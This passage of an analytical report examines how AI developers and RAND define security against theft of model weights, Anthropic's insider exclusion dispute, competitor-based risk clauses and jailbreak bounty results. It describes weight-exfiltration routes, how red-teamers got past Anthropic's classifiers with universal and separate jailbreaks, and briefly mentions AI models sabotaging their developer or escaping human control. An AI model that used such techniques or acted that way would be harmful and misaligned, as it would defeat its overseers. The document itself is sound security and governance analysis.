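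The researchers listed a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack. They also listed vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and vectors that several experts said attackers had used in cases that are not public.

Next, the experts scored each vector for each OC category, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). The score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation in that category is to carry out the attack. RAND told the experts what to assume:

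- The target is an average technology company with only the ordinary protections of SL1, the lowest security level. If the attack consists of defeating a particular defence, the target has that defence.
- The attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker to steal the weights, even if further steps remain.
- The attacker has to be willing to accept the cost and risk as well as able to carry out the attack.
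- If a category contains different kinds of attacker, the score describes whichever is best at that attack.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. The researchers disregarded a score if evidence directly contradicted it, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

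RAND used these scores to place each security measure at the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the vector it protects against. For example, if reading a computer's faint radio emissions scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5 (these scores are invented), shielding against it would enter the scale at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND then adjusted the resulting lists in further rounds with the experts to account for redundancy and for how the measures interact.

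The threshold is cautious, since a score of 2 adds a measure just as a score of 5 does. But the scores don't show how well the measures work, because they mostly describe attacks on a company with SL1 protections. A score of 4 for OC4 doesn't show what the same operation would achieve against a company with every measure on the SL4 list. A safety case needs an estimate of that, and RAND gives one only as the experts' overall judgement of each level.

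### What SL1 to SL5 promise

Each security level has a definition, which describes an outcome, and a benchmark, which lists the measures RAND estimates are the minimum needed for that outcome. The benchmarks are cumulative, so an SL4 system also needs every measure listed for SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Verb in the definition | Attackers | Some measures that the benchmark adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
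| SL1 | "can likely thwart" | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs | None specified |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most" | Professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, approval by several people | 2 |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most" | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output rate | 4 |
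| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | Top-priority operations by the top such institutions (OC5) | Completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by what the system can probably do, but defines SL5 by what somebody could plausibly claim about the system, which is a weaker condition because a plausible claim can be false. The word "most" weakens it further, because stopping 60 out of 100 top-priority operations would count as stopping most of them. RAND attaches no number to "likely", "plausibly" or "most", so a developer who cites a level in a safety case still has to supply the probability and the time period.

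RAND's introduction to the levels drops these qualifications and describes an SL5 system simply as one that "is protected from" top-priority operations. But RAND had good reason for the qualified wording, because it considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Several measures on the SL5 list still needed development, and RAND thought that completing the list would probably require help from the national security community.

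The limit on output rate, a measure at the higher levels, is meant to slow the theft of weights enough for defenders to notice. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, while the answers that users need are small. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte per second leave the storage system. Even an attacker in full control of the software would then need about 23 days to copy everything. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would not stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate users.

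Independent layers are meant to ensure that an attacker who gets past one control still faces another. If each layer had a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, an attack would get through two layers one time in 100, four layers one time in 10,000 and eight layers one time in 100 million. These illustrative figures would be far too low if one stolen administrator account opened several layers at once. RAND asks for four layers at SL4 because states may have large numbers of zero-days (software flaws the vendor does not yet know about) and other techniques years ahead of public knowledge.

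The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some wanted slightly more security at SL3, and others slightly less. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough against every attacker, and at the other, some claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

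Evidence that might settle the dispute is scarce. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on detected attacks would therefore be too low, and RAND warns that its own assessments may be too. For SL1 and SL2, a developer can cite a broad consensus that the listed measures suit the attackers, but anyone who cites the SL4 benchmark as evidence has to explain why the experts who consider it inadequate are wrong.

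### Where a single scale misleads

RAND defines each category of attacker as having all the capacities of the categories below it, but real attackers don't fit this ordering neatly. OC3 includes both a syndicate with ten professionals, a million dollars and no existing access, and a senior researcher with little money and a valid login. RAND acknowledges this mixture and explains that defending against either requires a comparable investment. The SL3 benchmark combines the measures for both.

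This is reasonable as a guide to spending, but it complicates the evidence. A failed break-in by outside hackers tests the claim about syndicates but not the one about insiders. The SL3 benchmark therefore includes red-team testing of insider threats too. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND could have put insiders in a separate category, but then the levels would no longer form a single scale.

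Using a single number also implies that extra strength in one place can make up for weakness in another. RAND explicitly rejects this, because every route to the weights has to be closed. If an attacker can try three independent routes, and the defence holds on them with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, the chance that it holds on all three is about 0.59. Raising the first probability to 0.999 barely changes the result, but raising the third to 0.90 increases it to 0.88. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker said that researchers at AI developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A company with a stray copy like that would fail the SL2 benchmark, however well it guarded its data centre.

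Completing the benchmark does not prove that a system meets the definition. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. It suggests using a benchmark to find out whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect. A company that does has reason to doubt that it is secure against the attackers matched to that level. Meeting every item removes that reason, but the company's multifactor login may still contain a flaw and its monitoring staff may still ignore an alarm.

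"We are at SL3" can therefore mean that the company has installed the listed measures or that it can probably stop OC3 attackers. An auditor can check the first meaning against the list. The second needs an argument, supported by evidence such as red-team results, about how well the measures work in this company. Feakins and colleagues' complaint about safety cases that jump from evidence to conclusion also applies here, because meeting the benchmark is only evidence for the claim that the company meets the definition.

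### From one attempt to a year

RAND's feasibility scores concern a single operation, while a safety case usually covers a longer period. Risk builds up over repeated attempts just as it does over a large class of attackers. Suppose that each operation by the named class has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights, and that the company faces 40 such operations in a year. Both numbers are illustrative. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

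1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87,

or about 87 per cent. With 10 attempts it would be 40 per cent. To bring the yearly risk down to 5 per cent with 40 attempts, the company would have to cut the risk per attempt to about 0.13 per cent, or one in 780.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. The 5 per cent might express doubt about whether a single flaw exists that every competent team could exploit. In that case 40 attempts carry the same 5 per cent risk as one. But attackers may also learn from each failure or buy access from one another, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. To turn a per-operation estimate into a yearly one, a company therefore has to estimate how many serious attempts to expect and how far their chances depend on the same flaws. RAND warns that many attempts raise the total likelihood of success, but it does not estimate how many an AI company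 will face.

### The scale in 2026

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top level, SL5, into detailed requirements. The preliminary draft, version 0.1, was written in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A copy updated on 4 June 2026 lists 43 controls in ten families. The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which companies have to plan years ahead.

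The draft assumes the same OC5 attackers as RAND, with 1,000 people and a billion-dollar budget, but it protects more than RAND did. Besides the weights, it covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, and the model's inputs and outputs. It aims to keep these assets intact and available as well as secret. Thiergart and colleagues also describe SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, omitting RAND's qualifiers "be claimed to" and "most". Because of these differences, two companies that both claim SL5 could be making different claims about different assets.

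In the proposed design, the company develops, trains and internally runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, where only approved and cryptographically signed code may run. A physical limit on bandwidth should prevent anyone from copying the weights out even if other defences fail. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it. Each device needs at least level 3 validation under FIPS 140-3. That standard grades a single component by its features, while RAND's scale grades the whole system by the attackers it can withstand.

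Meeting the draft would not be enough to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say that many other controls are necessary, including most of those in existing high-security standards. They do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. If these links cannot be secured, companies will have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training a model across several sites. Current AI chips also fall short of the requirements. The draft lists misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat but leaves measures specific to them for later versions.

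*AI Integrity* (2026) also applies the attacker scale to sabotage through backdoors and secret loyalties, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model. It recommends that NIST develop voluntary standards with three levels of protection, the upper two corresponding to the attackers of SL4 and SL5.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These are harder to guard than weights because they also exist in people's heads, and some are short enough to leak in a phone call. The extension keeps the five OC categories and 38 attack vectors and adds six more, such as reading over someone's shoulder and getting an employee to reveal information in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that even OC1 attackers could exploit several of the 44 vectors,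 including exposed passwords and former employees, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes.

The new insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, build on the levels for weights, and their main principle is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. From ISL3, the company sets up formal compartments, and at ISL4 it separates them cryptographically. ISL5 adds on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work on the insights. A company may reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so a statement of its security level is incomplete without the asset.

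The expert judgements behind ISL4 and ISL5 are less settled than those behind the lower levels. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. The 20 participants rated each attack vector as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. If a score mainly reflects how many experts said yes, a 5 can mean that everyone agrees an attack is possible, not that it usually succeeds.

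RAND calls the framework of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues "conditional rather than prescriptive". The framework describes the security an organisation would probably need to protect a certain insight against a certain class of attacker. The organisation still has to decide which insights to protect and which attackers to plan for.

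## Which attackers do AI companies and regulators leave out?

AI companies choose in their own safety policies which attackers to plan for, and Anthropic once published an unusually explicit list. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more dangerous. The ASL-3 Security Standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. It required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

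### The ASL-3 list

Anthropic spelled out which attackers it meant by "most".

| Group | Covered by ASL-3? | Anthropic's reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | Yes | |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | |
| Insiders without access to systems that process the weights | Yes | |
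| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No | Too few people to change the risk much |
| Insiders working for a state | No | The same |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | The model would not make them much more dangerous |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days | No | The same |

Anthropic called insiders "sophisticated" if they had access to these systems, regardless of their skill. A skilled hacker in the accounts department without that access would therefore count as a basic insider.

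Anthropic did not exclude targeted state attacks on the ground that they are too hard to stop. Its reason concerned what a state could do with the weights. The risk that a class of attackers C adds through theft is roughly

P(C steals the weights) × P(catastrophe | C has the weights).

Anthropic expected the second factor to be negligible for states, since a government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps undergraduates. It planned to confirm this by testing whether each model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. A model with that ability would probably need ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined. The exclusion therefore depended on evidence about the model's abilities, which a penetration test of the data centre could not provide.

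The argument is sound but incomplete, because it considers only what the state itself would do with the weights. The state's copy can leak again, or an official can sell it, and it may then reach the undergraduates. The second factor should include that possibility.

Whether a state attacker is in scope also depends on its methods. A spy agency is in scope when it scans the whole internet for badly protected servers and out of scope when it designs a new attack on Anthropic. This is not an error, since RAND's categories classify operations in the same way. But after a theft, investigators would have to decide which kind of operation it was, and a successful attack will tend to look sophisticated in hindsight. Anthropic therefore needs to define "novel" beforehand.

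Anthropic's ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, though a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3. SL3 covers a disgruntled senior researcher with access to sensitive resources, but ASL-3 excludes that researcher if the access includes systems that process the weights.

### Eight days in May 2025

Anthropic first excluded sophisticated insiders in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3.

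In its announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. Anthropic had also begun to limit the rate at which data could leave its secure systems, as RAND had proposed for its higher levels. Among other things, the company said it still had to improve protection against more sophisticated insiders. It had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and said it was applying the standard as a precaution.

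Anthropic called the change of 14 May a "minor revision" to a footnote, and gave a separate justification for each of the two abilities that triggered ASL-3. It argued that the danger from CBRN weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. Anthropic said the few employees who could steal the weights would not change this risk significantly. For models that could automate research, it was mainly worried that the AI itself would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

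Critics disputed both points. Thieves may want a model for its commercial value, and once a copy is circulating, many people can use it without safeguards. A model that can replace junior researchers could also help a less careful developer build more powerful systems quickly. Anthropic's point about sabotage also fits poorly with its own policy, which required the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that could automate research. If theft adds little to the danger from these models, it is unclear why the policy required protection against it.

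Another objection was that the classes overlap. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If a gang steals the password of an engineer who can reach the weights, it has the access of a sophisticated insider but is still an organised cybercrime group, which ASL-3 covers. Anthropic could hardly be highly protected against such gangs if anyone with that engineer's login could copy the weights. So even with sophisticated insiders excluded, Anthropic can safely leave out a control against dishonest engineers only if it would not also stop a thief using an honest engineer's account. Requiring a second person's approval would stop both, so the exclusion does not make it safe to leave out.

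Critics were suspicious because Anthropic relaxed the standard a week before it was due to take effect, which seemed unnecessary if its safeguards already met the old version. They conceded that the company might have complied throughout, for instance by using temporary measures that were too costly to keep. No public evidence shows a breach. But outsiders could not check, because they did not know how many employees the new exclusion covered or what counted as a system that "processes" weights.

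### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

That uncertainty led to a public dispute in November 2025. Anthropic does not run Claude only on its own premises. Amazon and Google also host it in their data centres, and Microsoft had just announced that it would do so too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued from this that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy. In Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), the argument runs as follows:

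1. ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams, and the policy makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. These companies process Claude's weights in ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive approved, an espionage team at one of them would have virtually unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights, for example by copying them from a machine's memory.

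Habryka estimated about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of this, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He did not claim that anyone had done it. His case counts against Anthropic's claim only if the attacker belongs to a class that Anthropic named. Even then, Anthropic gave no probability for "highly protected", so readers cannot tell whether a 6 per cent chance of an attempt is too high.

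Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud. Habryka reported that Clinton later said the 14 May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, likewise considered the scenario out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve such a theft. His main concern at this level of ability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought that stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that threat.

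Clinton's first reply implies that Anthropic is protected against cloud staff, while the appeal to the May update implies that it does not have to be. Both can be true, but a reviewer could check the first claim by testing a cloud provider's machines and the second only by interpreting the word "insider".

Habryka thought "insider" plainly meant someone who worked for Anthropic, perhaps including contractors. He and the people he had consulted had assumed that the exclusion covered about 50 to 100 people. He estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it also included cloud staff who could reach the machines. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's own people would outnumber the outsiders, and that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka objected that the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights", and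 that a data-centre executive plainly has such access. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and that he did not know why the footnote was worded differently.

By then the discussion had produced three definitions of a sophisticated insider.

| Who is a sophisticated insider? | How many people? | Does ASL-3 cover a cloud technician who can reach the machines? |
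|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to the systems | About 50 to 100 (Habryka) | Yes |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the systems | About 2,000 to 3,000 (Habryka) | No |
| Anyone authorised to access the weights | Mostly Anthropic's own people (Karnofsky) | Yes |

Karnofsky's definition brings the technician back into scope, so the question is whether the technician could get the weights out. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can access customers' data, and to an outside review that found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of success. He also cited Anthropic's own paper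 on what data centres would need to withstand such attackers, which he took as a sign that they did not yet meet those requirements. A supervised attempt to extract the weights from a machine like those that run Claude would be better evidence than either argument.

The difference in headcount is large enough to change the conclusion of a safety case. Suppose that each excluded person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 0.7 per cent with 75 such people and about 22 per cent with 2,500. The rate is invented and the independence is doubtful, but Anthropic's argument that the excluded employees were too few to matter depends on how many there are.

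A company can avoid this problem by defining each class with a test that an outsider could apply, such as "anyone whose account or building pass lets them reach a machine that holds the weights in memory, whoever employs them". It can then publish an approximate headcount. Habryka similarly asked Anthropic to define "insider" or to exempt the large cloud providers openly, which he thought would be reasonable. Karnofsky promised to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version, but he also concluded that such detailed commitments were probably unwise because nobody could know in advance which details would matter.

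### Anthropic's policy since 2026

The next version of Anthropic's policy, version 3, moved in the direction Karnofsky favoured. When introducing it in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet achievable. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it considered that contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated the measures it planned to take regardless of its rivals from those it recommended for the whole industry.

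Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this division. For a model that can help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, it plans protections at least as strong, applied to more kinds of use. For the industry, it recommends much stricter security for this second kind of model, "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

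Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4 once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, because users backed by leading states should then be unable to cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. At this threshold, a developer should also be able to argue that malicious insiders, whom Anthropic excluded in 2025, would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, even if they had the highest level of access, as its own chief executive does. Anthropic itself does not promise to reach SL4, but it plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development and the use of AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour.

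The recommendations also leave out a new kind of attacker, a rival bound by the same credible, industry-wide safety regime as the developer whose weights it might steal. Presumably this is because the rival would have to run a stolen model under the same safeguards, so the theft would add little risk of catastrophe. But a rival that steals the weights has shown that it breaks rules when it expects to get away with it, so the exclusion is reasonable only if the regime can detect a stolen model in use.

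*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic also gave up its commitment to pause development if it could not implement the required measures in time, but did not lower any existing protection. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more critical and describes the change as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

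The new policy is harder to break, but security claims made under it are also harder to test. Its main table describes attackers in broad terms, such as "well-resourced" teams, instead of listing them as the 2025 policy did. Habryka could construct a counterexample to the old policy because it named corporate espionage teams. That is harder to do with a policy that calls for "a strong argument", unless the company names the attackers in its argument. The details could reappear in the risk reports that Anthropic must now publish every three to six months, which describe the threats it considered and how effective its measures are.

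### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union

Google DeepMind refers directly to RAND's scale in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommends SL2 for models that could give dangerous help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can automate it.

SL2 is a modest level for a model that could help to build a weapon of mass destruction. Google DeepMind justifies it by arguing that the people who would benefit most from the model's help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. Anthropic excludes states on the grounds that they can steal the model but do not need it. Both arguments depend on thieves not passing the weights on to people who need them, so both would fail if a criminal group stole the weights to sell them.

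The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets security requirements for models with "High" or "Critical" capabilities. It relies mainly on practices such as threat modelling, layered defences and access control, and does not assign a RAND security level to each capability. This list of practices does not specify which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires the developer of a model that poses systemic risk to set a "security goal", which states the attackers that its security measures are meant to stop. The goal must include outsiders not working for a state, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must take account of what the developer's models can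 do now and are likely to do soon.

That list does not name states, so a developer has to include them only if it expects them to attack. A company with a leading model would find it hard to argue that it does not expect this. The requirement to cover insiders would also have raised the question about Anthropic's footnote, though the code does not make clear whether a cloud technician counts as an insider. Because the developer has to state the class of attackers in advance, a regulator can ask whether the class is wide enough and whether the measures stop the attackers in it.

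### Risk relative to competitors

In these policies, "relative" can also refer to marginal risk, which is easy to confuse with security relative to a threat class. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline situation, such as one in which nobody has AI or only the models of 2023 exist. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this approach generally sensible because marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six referred to this baseline explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

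Several AI companies have adopted policies that let them weaken their safeguards when other developers' safeguards are weaker. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a race against a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind allows itself to lower a model's security level if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

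The companies argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. Anthropic has since also argued, in version 3.4 of its policy, that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Williams and colleagues add that safeguards take time and money, so a company that adopts them alone may fall behind. The frameworks do not state this reason.

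To use its clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer lacks comparable safeguards and judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain better protected than the other developer and share evidence that it is.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can meet such conditions. A company finds it hard to judge even its own model's abilities, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, and it knows much less about a rival's. It may not see all the rival's safeguards either, because companies keep some secret and others leave no trace in a model's answers. Commercial pressure also tempts it to conclude that the rival is more capable or more careless than it is.

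Even with perfect information, the total risk might rise. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model could already help a terrorist who wants a biological weapon. A second unprotected model adds no risk only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone. The risk of accidents, such as harmful medical advice, grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model. If each of two models independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent.

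A similar calculation applies to theft. Suppose a criminal group has a 40 per cent chance of stealing a rival's model this year and a 5 per cent chance of stealing an equally capable one from the company. If the two thefts are independent, the group's chance of getting at least one model is 1 − 0.60 × 0.95, or 43 per cent. If the company relaxes its security so that its own risk of theft rises to 30 per cent, the combined chance rises to 58 per cent. The rival's weak security reduces the benefit of the company's protection, but much of that benefit remains. The company's choice makes no difference to whether criminals obtain a model of that kind only if the rival has published its weights, which raises the 40 per cent to 100.

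The competitors' baseline is therefore much more convincing when a rival has published its weights than when it has merely been careless. The EU code makes a similar distinction, exempting a model from its security commitment if a more capable model's weights are already available to download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code lets developers make the same comparison for safety measures other than security.

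They also worry about what happens when many companies reason this way. One careless developer could trigger a race to the bottom in which the others lower their safeguards to keep up. Or each company might accept a small increase in risk that looks reasonable by itself, while nobody tracks the total. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the other developer slows the race but does not prevent it, because a company can stay slightly safer than the worst developer while that developer gets worse.

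Anthropic and its critics both fear that the least careful company will set the standard, but they disagree about what would cause this. Anthropic expects it to happen if careful developers fall behind, while Williams and colleagues expect it if careful developers match their less careful rivals. Which is more likely depends largely on whether a company that holds back persuades rivals and governments to follow or loses influence, and neither side offers much evidence on that.

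Anthropic's current policy partly addresses the criticism that total risk goes untracked. Its risk reports must acknowledge significant absolute risk even when the company's own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report. These rules make the total harder to overlook, but they do not help Anthropic find out what safeguards its rivals have.

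A claim about marginal risk depends on how well other companies protect their models, unlike a claim of security relative to a threat class, such as "Crime syndicates will probably not steal these weights this year". "Weaker security here would add little risk to the world" can be true of a company that could not stop a hobbyist, if an equally capable model is already free to download. It can also become true or false when a rival publishes a model or improves its defences, even if the system that the safety case describes has not changed.

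The word "absolute" changes meaning in the same way. Absolute risk is the total amount of risk. A harmless model that anyone could steal may pose very little risk, so low absolute risk does not imply absolute security.

A safety case may need both kinds of relative claim, but they serve different purposes. Under Google DeepMind's clause, for example, the company compares its model with others to decide whether a lower security level is enough. It would still have to show that its defences stop the attackers at that level, and a rival's poor security is not evidence that they do.

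## How many successful attacks may a misuse safeguard allow?

Most people who want to misuse an AI model have no access to its weights. They type requests into it, and misuse safeguards are meant to stop them. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller AI models that read the conversation and block dangerous parts), ban suspicious accounts and search past conversations for signs of abuse. None of these safeguards works every time. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute got past the safeguards of every system it attacked.

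Developers' safety claims allow for the possibility that a model will sometimes give harmful help. Anthropic's ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as a duty to find the most likely ways AI could help someone get a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way of anyone trying them. Anthropic considered a stricter reading, under which safeguards would have to be 100 per cent effective or cover every path to harm, but rejected it because the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits. It also set no numerical target, because there are no real-world statistics from which to calculate the risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise sets the goal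 of showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low".

A developer could avoid the question by showing that its model is too weak to be dangerous, but that argument is becoming harder to make for biology. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, but its case now relies much more on the safeguards.

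### One leaked answer or a whole project

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a dangerous field, so an attacker can reuse it. Anthropic's safeguards mainly target what it calls "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which also leave the answers nearly as detailed and accurate as an unguarded model's. Jailbreaks vary in how many questions they work on and in how much they degrade the answers.

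This bar follows from the threat model. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that people with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon. A single leaked fact, such as a chemical formula that anyone can look up, therefore does not refute the safety claim. If a project needs 30 answers and the safeguards block each question independently with probability 0.1, the chance of getting all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. A real attacker's chance of success would be higher, because they can rephrase a blocked question or manage without the answer. A universal jailbreak also removes the independence, because a method that works on one question is likely to work on the rest.

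Anthropic admits that it may be wrong about the need for long guidance. A novice might get a good plan from the model in one sitting and then carry it out alone. Anthropic considers this less likely and provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis, though it thinks the safeguards reduce them too. If Anthropic is wrong, a jailbreak that works for only an afternoon could refute the key claim.

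### What the bounty hunters found

Anthropic tested early versions of its classifiers by paying outsiders to break them. The first programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Of the 405 people invited, 183 took part actively, according to MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Nobody found a jailbreak that drew out answers close to an unguarded model's on most of the target questions, though the active participants averaged only about 16 hours each.

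Anthropic opened the next test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told them whether each answer contained enough correct detail. Anthropic says that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and that four of them answered all eight. Each of the four spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and the mean was 50. After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three more hours of active work for the last one.

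HackerOne ran the bounty, and its *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives 339 as the total number of participants. It also reports that only one of the four winning teams used a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline-universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. So the 50 hours are the average time to finish the challenge, and there are only one or two observations of the time to find a universal jailbreak. The average also leaves out anyone who would have succeeded later, because the challenge ended after a week.

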